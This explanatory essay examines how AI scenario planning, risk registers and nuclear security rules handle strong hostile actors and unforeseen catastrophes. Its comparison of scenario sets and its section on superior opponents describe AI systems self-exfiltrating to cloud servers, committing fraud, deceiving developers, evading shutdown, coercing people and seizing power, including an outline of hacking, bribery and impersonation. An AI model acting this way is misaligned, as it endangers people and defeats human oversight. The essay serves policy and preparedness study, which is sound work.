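# How scenario planning for advanced AI handles strong hostile actors and unimaginable catastrophes

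## Scenarios, forecasts and risk registers

Scenario planning means describing several ways events could unfold and testing plans against each. American defence analysts developed it during the Cold War, and oil companies later took it up. Governments, AI companies and research institutes now apply it to advanced AI, meaning systems that match or outperform people across a wide range of work. They also use forecasts, official lists of risks, and exercises in which people act out a crisis. Critics say these methods tend to miss the cases that would do the most harm: an attack by an opponent at least as capable as the defender, and a catastrophe that nobody has thought to describe. How fair this criticism is depends partly on the method, because each is used for a different decision.

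### Four tools and the decisions they serve

A scenario is a description of events that could happen, not a prediction that they will. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI model that copies itself out of the company that developed it and onto rented cloud computers before it has been released. A government can use this scenario to work out who would notice if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency would have to consult, and what law would let it order a cloud provider to shut machines down. It can do this without knowing whether the event has one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, because the purpose is to decide what the government needs to be able to do.

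Planners normally work from several scenarios at once, called a scenario set. According to the research group Convergence Analysis, the simplest way to build one is to vary a single factor, such as when human-level AI arrives. A slightly more complicated way is to combine three guesses about that date with three about how hard it is to make such AI safe, which gives nine scenarios.

A forecast puts a date or a probability on an event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for human-level AI as of early 2026 in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. Prediction markets and models based on the growth of computing power pointed to the 2030s, while some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI labs, expected it within one to four years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate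 for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Forecasts help with timing, such as how soon a safeguard has to be ready, but much less with choosing the safeguard. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance still does not know whether any particular action would change that chance.

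A risk register is an official list of risks, each rated for likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of an internal security assessment, has 95 entries. It is meant to help people with limited money and time compare risks such as floods and cyber attacks and decide which to prepare for first. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials score each risk from 1 to 5 on both scales, where a likelihood of 1 means less than 0.2 percent and a 5 means more than 25 percent. They rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The government classes AI's overall effect as a chronic risk, a pressure that builds over years, and assesses it by a separate method together with climate change and antimicrobial resistance.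 AI also affects some acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. For example, it makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based game in which players take roles and respond to a crisis as it unfolds. In Intelligence Rising, for example, players act for governments and technology companies as AI advances. The game grew out of a survey of methods in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024). Exercises test whether the people responsible for a plan could carry it out. The 2001 Dark Winter exercise, about a smallpox attack on the United States, exposed problems that were worth knowing about however unlikely the attack was. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) lists these problems, which included hospitals with no spare capacity and conflicts between state and federal authorities.

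### What makes a hostile actor strong

A strong hostile actor is an opponent that intends harm and matches or exceeds the defender in resources or skill. A hacking group that would struggle against a national intelligence agency may therefore be a strong hostile actor for a hospital or a small AI company.

The most obvious strong hostile actor is a state. It has money, intelligence services and patience, it can compel its own citizens and companies to help, and it can try many things at once. The UK government's guide mentions cyber attacks on power grids, sabotage of undersea cables and disinformation as tools of states that have not declared war. A state-backed group gets money, tools or shelter from a government that may deny any connection, so a defender who judges the group by its size will underestimate it. An insider working for a state or such a group may be an unremarkable employee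 whose strength comes from combining the sponsor's resources with access the defender has already granted.

A hostile AI system is unlike the other hostile actors. It pursues goals its operators do not want and works against their attempts to correct or stop it, but it need not feel any malice. For planning purposes, "intends harm" only has to mean that the system's behaviour adapts to defeat the defence.

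That adaptation distinguishes all four from an accident. A storm's timing doesn't depend on when the backup generators are under repair, but a saboteur can wait for that week, and an insider may know the repair schedule. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide to sabotage, though a decent one to storms. The UK government partly allows for this by assessing malicious threats over two years, rather than the five it uses for accidents and natural hazards, because malicious threats can change faster. With AI, the distinction is harder to see from outside. Engineers can fix a malfunctioning system and confirm the fix by testing, but a hostile system might behave well during the test. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that open-ended testing cannot fully reveal the risks of systems with concealed capabilities or deceptive behaviour.

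The weak misuser wants to do harm but lacks the means. Carpenter and colleagues discuss the AI policy analyst Holden Karnofsky's argument that the people who want to make a biological weapon and the people who know how to are almost entirely separate groups, and that AI could give the first group the skills of the second. Withholding help makes sense against such a person. The AI model can refuse, the company can close the account, and the police can investigate. But a major state already employs experts and can try to steal the model, so refusals hinder it little. A state-backed group can use the state's experts, and an insider may be able to bypass the account controls. If the AI system itself is the opponent, a safeguard based on its refusals works only if it cooperates.

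Common ways of sorting AI risks don't separate weak hostile actors from strong ones. One scheme that Convergence Analysis reviews has four categories: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AI. Both the lone terrorist and the major state fall under "malicious use", so a planner who writes one scenario per category could write about the terrorist and leave out the state.

### Events that nobody has listed

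Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into three classes. The first contains events that people have observed, such as cyber attacks that use AI. The second contains events that have not happened but that somebody has imagined and recorded. The paper's example comes from American terrorism insurance, where the government has required insurers to estimate their losses from a radiological car bomb in Atlanta, though no such attack had happened in any city. The third contains unimagined catastrophes, whose mechanisms no planner has yet described. The paper labels these with a Latin tag meaning "known to God alone". Nobody can give a current example of one, since doing so would move it into the second class.

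The division does not match an older one about whether probabilities can be measured. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Roulette is a case of risk, while John Maynard Keynes in 1937 gave the prospect of a European war as an example of uncertainty. Everybody could name that event, but nobody had a scientific basis for estimating its probability.

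Many economists came to reject the distinction. *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay's 2020 essay on the book he wrote with Mervyn King, the former Bank of England governor, traces how this happened. The argument was that anyone whose choices do not fit some consistent set of probabilities will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss, so rational people must have such probabilities, whether or not they can state them. Milton Friedman concluded that we may treat people as if they put numbers on "every conceivable event". Kay replies that sensible people decline to bet on most things. That works better for individuals than for governments, which must have a budget, and a budget that pays for flood walls and not for AI security looks a lot like a bet. Even Friedman's version covers only conceivable events, so it does not help with events that nobody has conceived of.

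Kay and King call their concept radical uncertainty, and Kay explains that "we often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen." Carpenter and colleagues borrow the term for cases where the list of possible events is incomplete, and distinguish these from Knight's uncertainty, in which the list is complete but the probabilities are unknown. Kay and King also apply radical uncertainty to events that people fully expect but cannot usefully assign a probability to, such as the pandemic their book anticipated just before Covid-19 spread. Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. The UK government does give a future pandemic a 5–25 percent chance, but that estimate covers a whole class of events over several years rather than an outbreak in a particular place and month. Kay would probably distrust that estimate too.

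For AI, the useful distinction is the narrower one, between recognised dangers with uncertain odds and dangers nobody has imagined. A risk register can list a hostile AI system disabling a power grid while experts argue about the odds, but it can't list a disaster nobody has described. Insurers' experience suggests that this difference is real and expensive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found that insurers had competently priced recognised but uncertain dangers, such as damage to nuclear reactor cores and excess deaths in a pandemic. They had not anticipated the scale of the September 11 attacks or the knock-on effects of Covid-19 on business-interruption cover. Governments and markets may have done no better.

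### Kahn, Shell and the 9/11 Commission

Scenario planning began with strong hostile actors. According to INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND*, Kahn worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960, and then co-founded the Hudson Institute. In the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, he describes a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". His examples are about how a small war between enemies escalates, how opponents bargain, and how the fighting is brought to an end. If anything, the early work focused too much on the worst opponent. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was a very unlikely way for a war to start.

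Scenario planning moved into corporations from the late 1960s, a history that *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces through archives. The famous case is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack, who led the work there, admits that the first company-wide set of scenarios covered a wide range of futures but gave senior managers nothing they could act on. His team then considered what each oil-producing country would want, and concluded that Iran would try to raise prices rather than keep expanding production. Wack says this prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing.

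Historians are less impressed. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study of Shell's scenario archives, describes a good deal of later myth-making. It argues that the company also used scenarios to persuade, and sent the first batch to British and American policymakers to warn them about the oil producers' cartel. Shell's experience is therefore weak evidence that scenarios help people foresee shocks. Still, asking what other parties want seems like a real improvement on listing uncertainties, and it applies directly to hostile actors.

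The field's best-known phrase, "failure of imagination", comes from the September 11 attacks. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the US 9/11 Commission's report, found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. But the chapter also shows that some officials had considered similar attacks beforehand. In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" as a possible scenario, but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner crashed into the Pentagon, then rejected it as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea. In 1998, the White House counterterrorism official Richard Clarke ran a paper exercise about terrorists flying a stolen jet towards Washington. Pentagon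 officials said they could send up fighters but would need rules of engagement from the President, which they had no mechanism for getting. The exercise ended without a clear resolution.

The attack was, in the Commission's words, "imaginable, and imagined". Insurers had not considered it, but aviation analysts had it in their files, so which of the three classes it belongs to depends on whose list one consults. Carpenter and colleagues assume, in the mathematical model they build on those classes, that nobody forgets an event once somebody has imagined it. Real bureaucracies do forget. Clarke testified that there were tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, so officials would have had trouble spotting one more theory. Al-Qaeda was also not a strong hostile actor in terms of resources, which the Commission called trivial on a governmental scale. September 11 is a case of people dismissing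 a scenario, and we can learn less from it about what happens when the opponent is a major power.

### Predicting and then acting, or monitoring and adapting

In the usual style of government planning, which Mengesha and colleagues call "predict-then-act", governments rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. This is efficient when the prediction is roughly right, but it can fail badly when the prediction is slightly wrong. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but when a pandemic did come, the preparations had not allowed for a virus that spreads from people without symptoms.

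The alternative, "monitor-and-adapt", comes from research on deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. Planners look for measures that would help in many different futures, decide in advance which signs would make them change course, and watch for those signs. Kay similarly argues that planners should seek a robust and resilient plan, since nobody can know which plan is optimal. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already work this way. In AI the nearest equivalent is the "if-then commitment", in which a company promises specific safeguards if tests show that a model has a specific dangerous ability. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for governments, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research.

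In practice, governments both rank risks and prepare for emergencies in general. The UK government, for example, ranks its risks and also keeps stockpiles and response teams for consequences that many emergencies share.

Monitoring has a weakness because somebody must choose the signs. People can disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a system has crossed it, and Mengesha and colleagues note that such disputes have blocked action in climate negotiations. The 9/11 Commission describes a deeper problem. After Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies developed a method for avoiding surprise: think through how an attack might come, work out what its preparations would look like, collect intelligence on those signs, and set up defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The Commission found that, apart from work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the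 agencies had not regularly applied this method to al-Qaeda. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how a hijacked aircraft might be used as a weapon, so it had no list of signs to look for. The method starts from an imagined attack, so it cannot supply specific signs of a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. A strong hostile actor that knows which signs the defender is watching will also try to hide them.

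## Which cases get left out, and why

Several groups have published their AI scenarios in full, and four well-known sets each include both a powerful state and a hostile AI system. The simple claim that planners leave out strong hostile actors is therefore wrong. Some narrower cases are still missing, and no set can include an unimagined catastrophe.

### Four scenario sets compared

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. They differ in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has five scenarios that British departments can use to test their policies. *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios that about 30 security officials, AI researchers and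 industry representatives considered at a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Canadian think tank CIGI ran the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a single story with two endings. In the table, "superintelligence" means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work.

| Scenario set | Does a strong state act, and how? | Does a hostile AI system act, and how? |
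|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Yes. China steals American AI models with an insider's help, invades Taiwan and strikes American data centres. | Yes. One system escapes and commits fraud. In another ending, AI systems assassinate and extort leaders. |
| Government Office for Science | Yes. Hostile states launch cyber attacks and use AI agents to sway voters. | Yes. Rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown. In another scenario, AI systems conceal their goals while controlling critical systems. |
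| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Yes. The United States and China each control a superintelligence and may go to war. | Yes. A superintelligence gets people to work for it through jobs, threats or persuasion until it no longer needs them. |
| *AI 2027* | Yes. China steals an American company's model. | Yes. An AI system deceives its developers, and in one ending AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. |

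In the Centre's story, China's intelligence service behaves like a real opponent, and each side adapts to the other. China puts off stealing the leading American company's models, because the company would tighten its security after a theft and leave no second chance. It waits until the models are more useful, then steals them with the help of an insider who has worked at the company for two years. Later the United States disables much of the power supply to China's main AI site, which delays China by a month. China disrupts the grids near American data centres in return, but backup generators limit the damage.

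Two of the sets add AI companies as strong opponents. In one of the Centre's endings, American companies use Europe's dependence on their products to press for weaker regulation, and then begin to pull out. Cass-Beggs and da Mota imagine five companies that each control a superintelligence, with governments and armies working for them.

The British set covers hostile actors more briefly, usually giving hostile states a sentence or two of background in each scenario. The Government Office for Science does warn, however, that without government intervention AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms". The scenarios also leave out any response by the UK government so that departments can try out their own policies. That is reasonable, but it means the hostile states have no British defence to adapt to, so anyone using the set has to add the interaction between the two sides,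 for example by running a live game.

Some planners have instead given hostile actors too much attention, as RAND's nuclear planners did with surprise attacks. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 National Planning Scenarios were related to terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities the government needed. Most terrorist groups are weak compared with a major state, so a set of scenarios can include many hostile actors and still lack a strong one.

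The four AI sets are also less independent than they look. The Centre for Future Generations lists Kokotajlo, Cass-Beggs and da Mota among the experts who commented on its drafts. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite both the Centre's scenarios and *AI 2027*, and say they favoured extreme scenarios because others typically neglect them. Three of the four sets therefore come from a small circle of people who were already worried about these cases. They show that a planner who wants a scenario with a strong hostile actor can easily find one, but they are poor evidence of what an ordinary ministry, bank or hospital has in its plans.

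### The opponent that might lose

Most of the hostile AI systems in these sets are either fairly easy to beat or impossible to beat. In one of the Centre's scenarios, a system called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly from phishing and stolen cryptocurrency. Once outside researchers spot its writing style in several scams, the company, the US military's Cyber Command and the big cloud providers quickly shut it down. In the "Loss of control" ending, AI systems kill dozens of political and corporate leaders within 24 hours, and their successor easily puts down human resistance. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that once a rogue superintelligence can outthink humanity, it is "most likely too late to stop it", though they list last-ditch measures such as isolating data centres and shutting down much of the internet.

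The most useful opponent to plan for is one that wins or loses depending on how well the defender has prepared. Two published methods excluded an opponent of this kind, an AI system that is out of control but still beatable, though the choices behind this were defensible. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which give 512 combinations, and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out pairing AI that developers cannot reliably align with their own goals with AI that cannot greatly speed up AI research, reasoning that such systems were less likely to be highly capable, so misalignment mattered less. Cass-Beggs and da Mota started from 30 combinations of capability, controllability and number of leading developers. For the slower kinds of progress, they kept only the controllable versions, partly because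 less capable AI seems easier to control.

The Government Office for Science kept one such case, its "Open Frontier" scenario. The scenario has the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, yet operators sometimes lose control of their systems. Some of these systems run vast numbers of copies, accumulate resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. The situation is serious but not hopeless, so a department could use the scenario to test whether its plans would make any difference.

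The methods also have gaps around hostile states. The Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 factors to nine, dropping one on whether AI companies' security could stop theft by non-state actors. None of the 25 covered whether security could stop a state. The writers made China's theft a turning point in the story, although the method didn't call for it. The British set uses one security score for both whether AI stays under control and how well malicious actors exploit it. A future with obedient AI and very effective hostile states would get a middling score, and so could one with moderate problems of both kinds. The written narratives partly make up for this by describing the two separately.

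Better selection would fix these gaps, but it would not add an unimagined catastrophe, because all these methods start from factors that somebody has already listed. The Government Office for Science recommends using its scenarios to test plans against "unanticipated shocks". The scenarios may well help with this if a plan made for a familiar shock also works for an unfamiliar one.

### Why people overlook a missing category

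An incomplete list looks more complete than it is. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees*, using the kind of diagram engineers draw to break a failure down into possible causes. Their diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

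People who saw the whole diagram put 7.8 percent of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had put 39 percent of failures under those three branches, so the second group should have put about 47 percent under "all other problems". They put 14 percent there and spread most of the missing share over the causes they could still see. The battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. A third group saw a version without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and put 23 percent under "all other problems" when 61 percent would have been consistent with the first group's answers. Professional mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

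Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, argued that people may be sorting the causes differently as well as forgetting them. If there is no branch for ignition faults, someone might count one as a battery problem. This is still a problem for planners. If a register has an entry for cyber attacks but none for hostile AI, officials may assume that the first covers the second, and prepare for criminals who will stop once they are paid.

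The experiment tested individuals looking at a diagram. A team with months to work and outside reviewers should do better. The Centre for Future Generations asked its experts directly about gaps, but it asked them to comment on a draft, so they were in much the same position as the people who saw the shortened diagram. Reviewers might find more gaps if they wrote their own lists before seeing anyone else's.

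Tversky and Koehler (1994) offered a general explanation in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. If A and B are the two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the "support", is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Breaking a category into parts reminds people of evidence they would have overlooked. If A consists of A1 and A2, then s(A) is usually smaller than s(A1) + s(A2), so naming the parts raises the total. In one of their studies, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause at 58 percent on average. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent.

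A threat grouped under "other" will therefore tend to get too little weight, and a threat with several entries of its own may get too much. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people what they would pay for flight insurance. On average, they offered $14.12 for cover against terrorism but only $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. This may help explain how a planning set ends up with 12 terrorism scenarios out of 15, since each new scenario makes the threat more vivid and the next one easier to justify.

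Planners are also more likely to leave out cases that nobody can remember happening. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman found that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most of their participants wrongly thought that more English words start with R than have R as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letter. The American planning scenarios date from the years after September 11, when everybody could remember a terrorist attack, but there has been no disaster caused by a hostile superintelligence to remember. Mengesha and colleagues warn that governments without an explicit method for choosing scenarios will react to whichever risk is currently prominent.

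In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that films and novels distort our sense of which futures are realistic, an effect he called "good-story bias". Stories need heroes, a struggle and some warning. A film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no fight and no successor, would be dull, so few people make one, and the event comes to seem far-fetched. Bostrom supported this with argument rather than experiments. The bias can't explain why planners would leave out hostile AI altogether, since machines make good villains, but it better explains which kinds of hostile AI they include. An AI that begins with a wave of assassinations makes a better story than one that slowly makes a country's records unreliable, or one that fails, tries again and is never fully stopped.

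### Nobody can write a stronger opponent's best plan

Writers can't say how an opponent cleverer than themselves would attack. They can describe the best plan they can think of, but the opponent may have a better one. A club chess player facing a leading chess program is in the same position. The player can be almost certain of losing but can't say which moves the program will use, because anyone who could predict them all could play just as well.

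Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay about AI risk, calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Its example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Experts were confident it would win and could sometimes guess its next move, but other moves seemed to make little sense and still led to wins.

A written plan of attack therefore shows the minimum an opponent could do, but readers easily take it for the maximum. If the plan uses ordinary methods, they notice how the defender could have blocked it and conclude that the threat is weak. If the writer gives the AI a powerful new technology to get around the obvious defences, they call the plan science fiction. According to Nintil, many people reject the whole subject because well-known versions of the argument rely on developments such as advanced nanotechnology appearing overnight. As a result,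 surprisingly few people had described in any detail how an AI would win.

A far-fetched story about an AI attack might make readers less worried about AI attacks in general. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) reported an exception to support theory, in which people judged a category less likely when they saw unusual examples followed by "any other" than when they saw only its name. For example, death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" seemed less probable than death from disease.

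The scenario writers have found ways around the problem, though with drawbacks. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mostly use comparisons. They compare controlling AI to children trying to keep adults locked in a room and, as AI improves, to ants trying to stop a corporation from building a power plant. This conveys the difference in ability without claiming to know the AI's plan, but it is of little use to an emergency planner. The Centre for Future Generations starts its "Loss of control" ending with the assassinations, then explains how the AI systems prepared for them.

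Experienced intelligence officers could probably draft a plan about as good as a hostile state's real one, even without the state's secrets or budget. Nobody could draft a plan as good as one made by an AI system that plans better than any person.

The limits of human foresight matter less if planners need only the outline of a hostile AI system's plan. Nintil rejects the strongest claim about those limits, that people cannot even conceive of the kinds of action a superior intelligence would take. Someone in the tenth century could not have thought of air conditioning, because the physics was unknown. Today we know the relevant physics fairly well, so we can guess the main steps even if the details surprise us. A hostile AI system would try to protect itself and get resources, probably by hacking, bribery and impersonation at first. The essay expects real surprises mainly in software, where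 attackers have already found ways in that almost nobody would have predicted. It seems right that planners can foresee the main steps without the details, just as a chess player can't predict a program's next ten moves but knows that it will attack the king and take any undefended piece.

The essay then sets aside the science fiction by assuming no advanced nanotechnology, no runaway self-improvement, and no ability to manipulate people beyond that of a very good con artist. The remaining AI would resemble the staff of Google if they could share thoughts directly, remember as much as they liked and think a hundred times faster. The author believes that even this would threaten humanity's survival if it had enough time.

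Sceptics reply that a clever AI would not necessarily be powerful. Adam Elkus argues this in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), using the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of "friction", meaning everything that goes wrong when a plan is carried out. He complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans meet any friction. The worst friction comes from other people. Vladimir Putin had a state, an army and spies in Ukraine, but before the 2022 invasion people at every level told their superiors what they wanted to hear. An AI system without a body would also depend on people, who might lie to it, cheat it or fail to do what it asked. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have colluded to trick the software that manages them so that it raises prices.

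The chess comparison has a weakness. In chess, both sides start with equal forces and see the whole board, and the rules never change, whereas a hostile AI system might start with very little. Nintil accepts much of this, and points out that an AI system stranded in the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. Intelligence is also less useful where events are noisy. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, and there may be no set of actions that reliably starts a civil war in Brazil.

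But friction limits control more than it limits damage. Putin's plan failed, and the war was still a catastrophe. An opponent that only wants to disable a power grid needs far less cooperation than one that wants to run a country. Small advantages can also decide a contest, just as an investor who beats the market slightly every year ends up with a fortune. And if an AI system would struggle to organise people, so would a government. Elkus cites the public health authorities' failure to get Americans to wear masks to show how little a great deal of brainpower can achieve, but those authorities would be on the defending side.

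Elkus admits that none of these objections decisively refutes the takeover scenarios. They work better as an argument about how to write such scenarios. A hostile AI system that had to deal with bad information, unreliable helpers and failed plans would be more believable, and it might also lose.

### Ridicule, secrecy and nobody in charge

One reason an institution may leave out a scenario that people have already thought of is fear of looking foolish. The New Atlantis essay calls the takeover stories "bad science fiction" and suggests that they appeal to nerds because intelligence always wins in them. An official who proposes such a scenario at a meeting can expect similar remarks. The military planners who turned down the hijacked-airliner exercise before September 11 responded in a similar way, though more politely. It is hard to say how common this is because people seldom record dropping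 an idea to avoid embarrassment. Cass-Beggs and da Mota seem to expect some resistance, since they ask readers to keep an open mind about the scenarios and consider "What if they occurred?"

Secrecy makes it difficult to test whether governments have left out a case. A case that is missing from the UK's public risk register could still be in the internal assessment behind it. The Ottawa workshop took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. This probably helped intelligence officials speak freely. Critics who only have the public documents may therefore overstate how much governments have missed. But for most defenders a secret scenario is little better than a missing one, because a hospital or a small AI company cannot prepare for a scenario it is not allowed to read.

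Governments also have to be careful about whom they accuse. The British scenarios name China as a supplier of AI and a competitor of the United States, but they refer to the states that use AI agents to sway voters only as "hostile states". The scenarios from think tanks, which have less need to be diplomatic, describe China stealing AI models. Diplomacy is probably why the British scenarios don't name the attackers, though a set written for every department may not need names. A planner who does not know which state is attacking cannot ask what it wants, the question that helped Wack's team at Shell anticipate Iran's behaviour.

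Official scenario sets also have to look fair. The Government Office for Science says it added a scenario, "Augmented Growth", partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Ministers need to think about the benefits of AI, but the set still has only five scenarios, so the hopeful one takes a place that could have gone to one about a hostile actor.

Finally, a scenario gets left out if no department wants to take it on. The British office encourages each policy team to ask what a scenario would mean for its own area. This works well for job losses or schools. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control could involve the police, the armed forces, energy companies, cyber security agencies and foreign governments, and each could reasonably think that another should take the lead. Rules about what belongs on a risk register, such as time limits and minimum likelihoods,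 can give them a further reason not to take it on.

A small pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues supports this explanation. They took scenarios involving AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyber attacks, concentration of power, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For each scenario, they judged whether the government could use particular response capabilities in time without having prepared them. Existing institutions could provide several of the capabilities at short notice in the biological and cyber scenarios, but were less able to do so for loss of control and concentration of power. The result is tentative because the researchers made the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list. It is to be expected, though, since governments have had health agencies and cyber security centres for years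 and have no equivalent for an AI system that will not shut down. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a single unprepared agency could cause the whole response to fail.

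## Deciding how strong the hostile actor is

Writers who begin with the story tend to give the hostile actor whatever strength the plot needs, which may be why so many AI systems in published scenarios are either easy to shut down or unstoppable. Security planners usually start by listing what the opponent has, such as people, money, time, equipment and help from insiders, before asking what it might do. American nuclear regulators have worked this way since 1979.

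### The opponent a nuclear plant must stop

Nuclear regulators call the defined opponent that a site must be able to withstand a "design basis threat". According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, the American version lists the general attributes of people who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant to release radiation. The operator learns what kind of attackers to expect, but not how they will attack, and must design a defence for its own site.

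The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rewrote the list after September 11. In its *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the attackers are willing to kill and to die. They can come as one group or several, and may have help from insiders and use cyber attacks. The Commission gives the number of attackers and their exact weapons only in restricted documents, which it can update as intelligence changes without rewriting the rule.

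The number of attackers was disputed. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11. The Commission replied that the US government, in its terrorism report for 2001, had counted four separate but coordinated hijackings, not one attack by 19 people. The FBI had counted a single act by four teams. A planner who bases an opponent's size on a past attack therefore has to decide what counts as one attack, since September 11 could justify a force of four or five people or one of 19.

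The Commission based the opponent's strength on the largest force it thought private guards could reasonably be required to face, rather than on the strongest group that might attack. Guards can generally use only weapons that civilians can buy, so the Commission thought it unreasonable to require a defence that needs military ones. It said that cost played no part, because the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate. The advocacy group Public Citizen argued in a court brief that the rule should not depend on what private guards can handle.

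It would be absurd to penalise a power company for failing to repel an army. But the Commission's method measures how strong the defender is, and people can easily mistake the result for a measure of the danger. The Commission accepts that it could reasonably add a stronger opponent to the rule if guards got better equipment, so the official threat could grow even if potential attackers had become no stronger.

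An older rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), usually known as 10 CFR 50.13, does not require operators to add protection specifically against an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". It dates from a time when people feared Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The Commission's 2026 rules for advanced reactors repeat the exclusion almost word for word in a section called *Attacks and destructive acts*.

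The two limits differ because the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on who sent them. A large, well-armed terrorist group could exceed it without being an enemy state. If an attack passes either limit, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regards the defence as a responsibility it shares with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the police and other agencies. It expects the plant's guards to keep resisting, though less and less effectively, and it encourages plants to agree plans with the local police in advance.

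Some commenters asked for a clear line between the company's duty and the government's. The Commission replied that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable", and that companies and agencies should coordinate their plans. That makes sense during an attack, when nobody should be arguing about whose job it is, but it is less helpful when agencies set their budgets, because a shared duty does not by itself require any agency to show that it could reach a particular plant in time with enough force. The Commission also cannot order troops to a plant.

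The arrangement also relies on the guards being there. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed looser requirements in *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), and estimated that they would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years while maintaining protection against credible threats. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disagrees. According to its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the proposal would let owners dismiss their armed responders and rely on local police, who might arrive late and lack the training. If so, the defence on site could become weaker even if the assumed opponent stayed just as strong.

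### RAND's five classes of attacker

AI companies have to protect their trained models from theft. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, sorts possible thieves into five classes of "operational capacity" and defines a security level for each.

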